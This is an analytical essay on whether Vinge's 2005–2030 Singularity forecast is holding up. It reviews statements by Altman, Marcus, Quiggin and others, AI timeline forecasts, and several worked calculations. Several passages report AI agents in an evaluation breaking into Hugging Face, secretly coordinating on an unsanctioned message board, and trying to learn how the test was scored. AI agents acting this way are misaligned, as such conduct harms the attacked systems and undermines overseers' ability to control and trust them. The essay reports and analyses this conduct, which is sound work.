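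If commentators who say the Singularity has arrived mean the event Vinge forecast, then it came between 2005 and 2030 and Vinge was right. Altman's 2025 essay suggests that Altman meant something else. He expects the Singularity to happen "bit by bit", as people get used to each new ability and start to take it for granted. He pictures progress as an exponential curve that is always "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

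This is a good description of exponential growth, and it is also why his Singularity has no date. If ability grows as e^(*kt*), then over any period of length *τ* it multiplies by

e^(*k*(*t* + *τ*)) / e^(*kt*) = e^(*kτ*),

which does not depend on *t*. The curve looks the same from every point on it, so people could have announced this kind of Singularity in 1926 with as much reason as in 2026. Moravec's toy model of a runaway, in which speed grows as 1 / (1 − *t*), is different because it does single out a moment.

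Altman also wrote in 2025 that humanity had already passed the "event horizon" and was "close to building digital superintelligence". So for him the Singularity could begin before anyone had built a superhuman intelligence, whereas for Vinge, building one is the Singularity. Altman also called ChatGPT more powerful, "in some big sense", than any human who has ever lived, but his reason was that hundreds of millions of people rely on it, which doesn't show that it is more intelligent than a human.

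His prediction that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights" has held up well. Claude's algorithm for 3-SAT is a clear example.

In the ABC News report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. In 2025, Altman had claimed only a "larval version" of self-improvement, in which AI tools help people build better AI. METR's measurements at Anthropic indicate that the larval version is real, but a full version would need no people.

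On a podcast released on 6 December by the investment firm a16z, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. This puts the singularity in the future, which contradicts what he had said in July. He also doubted that people could safely "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help), and he evidently thinks nobody has done so yet. He said he could make no confident prediction about 2029.

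In the same interview, Altman used a definition much closer to Vinge's. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge expected people to lose this ability. Enforcing such a limit would prevent the Singularity as Vinge described it, but his dates could still prove correct, because a machine slightly more intelligent than any person would be allowed and would still count as superhuman. Vinge thought laws of this kind were futile. Altman said the limit need not last forever, because "I think people will get smarter", which is what Vinge called intelligence amplification.

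Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. He described the world as "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). This places the singularity in the future and is compatible with Vinge's end date of 2030.

### Not now

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman within a week, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They are among the few critics who start from Vinge. They attribute to him a Singularity in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, too fast for people to predict or control. In their view, today's systems do neither.

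Riemer and Peter argue that language models don't improve themselves, because a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, stay fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Producing a better model takes another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. All this is right, but Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine to design a better machine, not to alter itself, and a model with fixed parameters can work on its successor. Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and write code that improves AI systems, though always in projects that people start. That concession is a large one, because METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up in research to AI. But people still start the projects, so Riemer and Peter are right that no runaway self-improvement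 has begun.

Vinge's dates don't cover a runaway, so only half of their argument bears on his forecast.

That half concerns the word "surpass". Riemer and Peter argue that people and machines are not climbing the same ladder, because human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and that asking which is more intelligent therefore makes no sense. A small example shows what is right in this. Suppose a machine scores 9 for reasoning and 2 for practical sense, while a person scores 5 and 6. If reasoning carries a share *w* of the total weight, the machine comes out ahead when

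9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*),

that is, when *w* is above one half. Nothing in the scores reveals the correct weight, so the question has no answer until somebody chooses one.

The difficulty disappears if the machine is ahead on both scores, because it then wins however they are weighted. Vinge's strict definition, which requires a lead in every dimension, therefore makes sense without a single scale of intelligence. If the comparison is meaningless, as Riemer and Peter argue, they also have no basis for reporting that machine intelligence fails to exceed human intelligence. They do accept that AI "vastly exceeds us at some tasks".

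They saw the Hugging Face break-in as a security failure at OpenAI, whose models had "simply optimised to solve the test". Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the AI did not set its own goals or sustain itself, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. METR's later "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents showed more initiative than "simply optimised" implies, but they were still working on a test that people had given them.

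Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies' claims, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had defined the term. He noted that Musk had said much the same in January and called Altman's 2025 essay self-contradictory. He thought Hassabis's "foothills" claim was safer.

Marcus then tried several definitions. He argued that technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch it off and a person at OpenAI had started the evaluation that led to the break-in. OpenAI's pause that autumn supports his point about control. The merger of people and computers that Kurzweil expects has not happened, and there is no general abundance.

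Marcus's most relevant test for Vinge's forecast uses Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. In a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, Marcus listed ten things that AI should be able to do if it matches or exceeds the best humans. He later judged that current systems could do at most two. He wrote this before the mathematical results of October and November, but success in one field could not make AI able to do the other eight.

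He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that large employers had begun to hire again after expecting AI to take over more work. That is weaker evidence, because some of the executives blamed the cost of AI as well as its limitations, and a system can be highly capable but too expensive for most jobs.

Unlike Riemer and Peter, Marcus judged the years left in Vinge's window. He wrote that superintelligence would "most likely" not arrive this decade, and he said without hedging that no single moment worth calling the Singularity would occur in that time. If he is right, Vinge's forecast will fail or come within a few months of failing. But a count of two out of ten describes the summer of 2026 and doesn't measure the rate of change, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in about a year. Marcus concedes that superintelligence may arrive someday and that people could lose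 control of it if they do not get much better at AI safety.

On 19 October 2026, the Australian economist John Quiggin wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* that "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away" (Quiggin, 2026), a reference to the old joke that fusion is always 20 years away. His evidence was his own review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, *Singularity draft review*, which he had posted on the blog Crooked Timber as John Q (2005).

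The review turns on the elasticity of demand for computing, *ε*, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the price *p* falls by 1%, they use about *ε*% more. Total spending is price times quantity, so it varies as

*p*^(1 − *ε*).

If the price halves every two years for twenty years, spending on computing quadruples when *ε* is 1.2, stays the same when it is exactly 1, and falls to a quarter of its original level when it is 0.8.

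Quiggin concluded that the economy stands on a "knife-edge". If *ε* stays above 1, computing takes over more and more of the economy, and the economy starts to grow as fast as computing. He had seen this in communications, where productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. If *ε* is below 1, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy continues as before. Growth continues at about 3% only if *ε* stays close to 1. That could happen if many problems resemble weather forecasting, in which steady improvement takes exponentially more computation, the same relationship as Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint.

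On 29 November, nine days after the release of the Riemann proof, Quiggin reposted the review with a new introduction and a less confident verdict. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, described two outcomes. In the first, superintelligent agents become real and AI takes over the economy. In the second, AI transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leaves most others largely unaffected, and investors lose most of what they have spent on data centres. He found the second "a bit more plausible" at present, but added that "no one can tell for sure".

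He linked to a chart of flattening spending on AI tokens. If spending is flat while prices fall, *ε* is about 1, which is bad for investors who need revenue to grow. Flat spending is weak evidence about how intelligent the systems are, because a system can improve and get cheaper at the same time.

Growth figures have the same limitation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no obvious acceleration in American growth between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. This counts against Kurzweil, who expected technology to lift growth well before 2045. Vinge expected the great changes to follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so ordinary growth before then is no evidence against his dates. The lack of acceleration does suggest that Quiggin's superintelligent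 agents are not yet in use.

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, has called it "completely baseless" to claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030, the last year in Vinge's forecast. Her criticism, made in a video quoted in Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), was not aimed at Vinge. She argued that such claims depend on machines building smarter machines, and that nobody can specify the operations this would take, because anyone who could would already have built the smarter machine.

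Olle Häggström, who works at the same institute, replied that Hattiangadi's argument proves too much, because it implies that nobody could ever have had grounds to expect any invention before it existed. He quoted the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that a Stone Age thinker who could foresee the wheel would already know how to build one. Her argument is also hard to apply to AI, because developers train their systems and often cannot specify the operations that produce a new ability even after the system has it. She did not rule out 2030, since a claim without a basis can still turn out to be true.

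### Disputes about facts and about words

| Commentator | Verdict | What they were judging | Bearing on Vinge's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys Who Cried AI | Missed | The thirty years in the abstract | Covers 2023 only |
| Pesce | In the run-up | How the approach feels | None, as he gives no end date |
| Altman, July 2026 | Begun | A gradual transformation | A hit only if gradual change counts |
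| Altman, December 2026 | About to begin | AI that people cannot understand | Fits the window, with no date given |
| Riemer and Peter | Not now | Superhuman, self-improving AI | Leaves 2030 open |
| Marcus | Not this decade | Several definitions, including Good's | Predicts a miss |
| Quiggin | Uncertain, probably not soon | AI that takes over the economy | Indirect |
| Hattiangadi | No basis for expecting it by 2030 | AI smarter than people | Leaves 2030 open |

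Altman and Marcus would probably still have disagreed in July even if both had been given a complete and accurate record of what today's systems can do, because they were using different definitions. Altman could have cited the record as proof that a transformation was under way, and Marcus could have pointed to the tasks that AI could not yet do. Vinge's definition is nearer to the one Marcus took from Good. Such a record would not settle the archive's dispute with Vinge's defenders either, because that dispute is about which of his sentences to score.

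Riemer and Peter's disagreement with Altman has narrowed since July. Altman now describes full self-improvement as something people have yet to start, as Riemer and Peter argued. The two sides still disagree about whether "smarter than people" means anything, which no test result can settle.

Marcus's prediction is a factual claim that can't be checked yet. He could agree with someone who expects superhuman intelligence by 2030 on how to define it and on everything AI can do today, and still disagree about how quickly AI's remaining weaknesses will disappear.

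## What do forecasters expect before the window closes?

Marcus expects no superintelligence this decade. Several people who forecast AI professionally or publicly now expect it well before the end of 2030, and some moved their dates sharply in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They often forecast something short of the superhuman intelligence Vinge predicted, and nearly all of them assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

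### The short forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when two kinds of AI will arrive. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the first in 2027 and put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

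The automated researcher would be superhuman in one important field, which is less than Vinge meant, but it matters to his forecast because it could build AI that is superhuman in the others. The expert-beating AI would easily meet his 1993 definition. It would also come close to meeting his stricter 2010 definition, falling short only if "virtually all" leaves out something important.

Their methods mostly extrapolate how much AI already speeds up research. A straight-line extension of the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027 for the automated researcher. Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. The group also took its full model of AI progress and kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress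 1.7 times by November 2026, a figure based on its reading of METR's report. In half of those, the automated researcher arrives by February 2027.

That last result deserves caution because, three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by then. The group is therefore basing its forecast on a small and unusual set of simulations, and it has not worked out where the model went wrong. The methods also rely on much the same evidence, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

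Small changes in a growth rate can move such dates by years. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their favourite way of forecasting when AI will take over coding. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, they estimate how long *u* − 1 takes to double and extend the trend to the level *U* that full automation requires. With a doubling time of *d*, the wait is

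*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Suppose AI doubles programmers' speed today and full automation means a 33-fold gain, which is five doublings away. If each doubling takes three months, automation arrives in March 2028. If each takes six, it arrives in mid-2029, and if each takes ten, in early 2031, just after Vinge's window closes.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave an even earlier date for superintelligence, but only as a naive extension of the trend. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that it would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to an automated researcher by the end of 2028. He also worried that some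 people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

The forecasting group Sentinel asked about something closer to Vinge's event, AI that is "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". This is stricter than Vinge's own standard, which did not include "much". Earlier in 2026 the group's five forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe. The middle date, 2031, falls just outside the window. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the news site Defense One, reported that by November the group had moved its forecast to about 2028.

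OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a goal, not a forecast. But companies' public dates have been less overoptimistic than their critics assumed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that things company leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as promised. When OpenAI restated its goal in September, the deadline was 18 months away. If the same ratio holds over longer periods, which nobody has shown, the researcher will arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

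Anthropic's best-known forecast, which it gave the White House in March 2025, is nearly due. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found key parts of that description unclear. Claude has reached that level in mathematics, but the public evidence doesn't show that it has done so in most other disciplines.

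### The long forecasts

The largest current panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey covered AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, expected it in 2047.

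Those dates are conditional, so the median expert's answers imply a chance by 2039 of only

0.80 × 0.25 = 20%,

and a smaller one by 2030. But the question also requires a commercial product at a limited price and a majority vote. A superhuman machine that a company kept in its laboratory would satisfy Vinge and not the panel. The panel also answered months before METR's report and the autumn's proofs.

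Forecasts on Metaculus fell between these extremes. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, recorded the community's median dates in February, ten months ago, as February 2028 for "weakly general" AI and July 2033 for general AI. Neither milestone is the superhuman intelligence Vinge forecast. To count as general AI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test and be able to assemble a model car by robot, so poor robotic dexterity could delay that milestone past 2030 even if a superhuman mind already existed.

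| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast | Method | Match with Vinge's event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Extrapolation and a model | One field only |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Extrapolation and a model | Close to the strict definition |
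| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI replaces AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement | One field only |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Forecasters' judgement | Close, and probably stricter |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal | One field only |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | General AI, including robotics | July 2033 | Crowd median | Human-level, but needs a body |
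| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at desk work | 2050, if before 2100 | Survey | Very broad, but below the best people |

### How far the dates have moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have for years published their median estimates of when AGI will arrive. They now use "AGI" to mean roughly the AI described above that outperforms experts.

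| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If "2027" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's date slipped by about three and a half years in twelve months, to December 2030, the last month of Vinge's window. It slipped because AI had improved less than expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher, had thought that by the summer of 2025 AI might be able to complete eight-hour programming tasks with a 50% success rate, but it couldn't. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210, but without a very large jump.

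Forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had taken a more conservative view of "AI 2027" from the start, observed that its authors had moved towards that view during 2025 before two of them "snapped back". The 2025 change was slight in August and large in November.

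Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but there is a limit to how much their probabilities should move on average. Let *p* be the probability someone gives to an event happening by a fixed date. If they update correctly, the squares of all later changes in *p*, until the answer is known, will add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Starting from even odds, that is 0.25. Suppose a forecaster went from 50% to 20% and back to 50%, roughly the shape of Kokotajlo's path for AGI by the end of 2027. The two changes contribute 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and since the forecaster is back at even odds, we should expect another 0.25. The expected total is then 0.43, compared with 0.25 at the start. One case can't prove much, but this looks like a forecaster who gives the latest news too much weight.

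Mowshowitz complained instead that people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. Either way, forecasters' agreement in November was partly a shared reaction to one report about one company. METR itself would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario, later revised to about 75%. But in November the group judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario. At the 65% pace, the scenario's run from automated coding to superintelligence would have ended in mid-2029, still inside Vinge's window, though Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing to delay it.

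Forecasters who give the latest dates have a worse record on recent progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. These errors can be large. In spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. By Naam's figures, the best model available on 1 September 2026 had already reached 26.7 hours on benchmarks.

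### The case for a miss

A forecaster who is wrong about benchmarks can still be right about superhuman intelligence. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, he and Lifland disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal. If benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, AI could pass all of them by 2028 and still be decades from replacing people. Events since 2025 have not refuted this view, and the large gaps Naam found between benchmarks and companies' own data support it. METR's report is harder for Erdil to dismiss than benchmark results, because it concerns the speed of actual research.

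Others doubt the technology itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in March 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. He may have been literally right, since much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, but his claim has proved a poor reason to expect slow progress. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models could not keep learning after training as an employee does. The proofs of 2026 don't resolve that objection, because a model can prove a theorem without being able to keep learning.

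The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the same objection in June 2025 and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Sceptics who point to real-world delays have a stronger argument about the consequences of superhuman intelligence than about its arrival date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt inventions slowly and risky uses need testing in real conditions. But the superhuman intelligence Vinge forecast could emerge in a data centre before any of this adoption or testing took place. Slow construction would delay it only if it needed many more chips than companies can make and power by 2030.

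The growth in training computation might be hard to sustain. It has increased ten-million-fold over a decade, or about fivefold a year, and four more years at that rate would multiply it by about 630. If chips double in power every two years, they will supply a factor of 4. The remaining factor of nearly 160 would have to come mainly from buying more chips and running them longer. If it came from purchases alone, xAI's $3 billion chip bill from 2024 would grow to about $470 billion. Companies could not spend that much for long without enormous revenue, so Quiggin's question about spending matters here. The best reply is Kaplan's evidence that better methods have lately accounted for much of the progress, although researchers also need computers to find those methods.

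### What would excuse a miss

In 2008, Vinge allowed one exception to his forecast, a showstopping catastrophe. If a nuclear war destroyed the chip industry in 2028, for example, the forecast would go untested. An investment crash would not count as an exception, because he expected superhuman intelligence despite ordinary economic ups and downs.

A deliberate slowdown is now a serious possibility. The AI Futures Project calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic wants the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a joint statement in which leaders of the main AI companies said that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.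 Vinge also thought competition would make it hard to hold back. People who expect superhuman intelligence soon are using their forecasts to argue for a pause, which could help make those forecasts wrong.

If such a pause held, Lifland and colleagues would have an excuse for a missed forecast because they stated the condition in advance, but Vinge would not, because he predicted that governments would fail to stop the work. A worldwide halt through 2030 would make him wrong about both the date and his claim that competition guaranteed the Singularity. If a one-year pause delayed the event from 2030 to 2031, he would narrowly miss the date, but the delay would not refute his claim that nobody could prevent the Singularity.

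The difference can be large. Let *p* be the chance of superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030 if nothing interrupts the work, *d* the chance of a slowdown that prevents it until later, and *c* the chance of a catastrophe that does. The overall chance is then

(1 − *d* − *c*) × *p*.

If *p* is 70%, *d* is 20% and *c* is 5%, the overall chance is about 53%. Vinge's forecast makes an exception for catastrophes, but excluding them raises his chance of success only to 55%. A forecaster who also excluded slowdowns could give 70% under the same assumptions.

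The forecast is hard to judge if a disaster, such as an attack by AI agents that kills thousands of people, leads governments to ban further work. The fairest reading of "showstopping" is that the damage itself must make the work impossible. If governments close intact laboratories, they have stopped the work by choice, which Vinge said people could not do.

A quiet 2031, with no catastrophe and no superhuman intelligence, would count against more than his date. Take the earlier illustration, with *q* as the chance that superhuman intelligence ever arrives and a 10% chance that it misses the window if it does. Treating all of that 10% as lateness, someone who began with *q* at 60% should lower it after a miss to

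0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40) ≈ 13%.

Someone who began at 95% should still be at about 66%. How AI was progressing at the time would matter more than either calculation. If systems were still improving quickly in 2031 and had only one or two weaknesses left, it would be natural to conclude that Vinge was a few years early. If they had stopped improving while faster chips went unsold, the outcome would look much more like his "Age of Failed Dreams".
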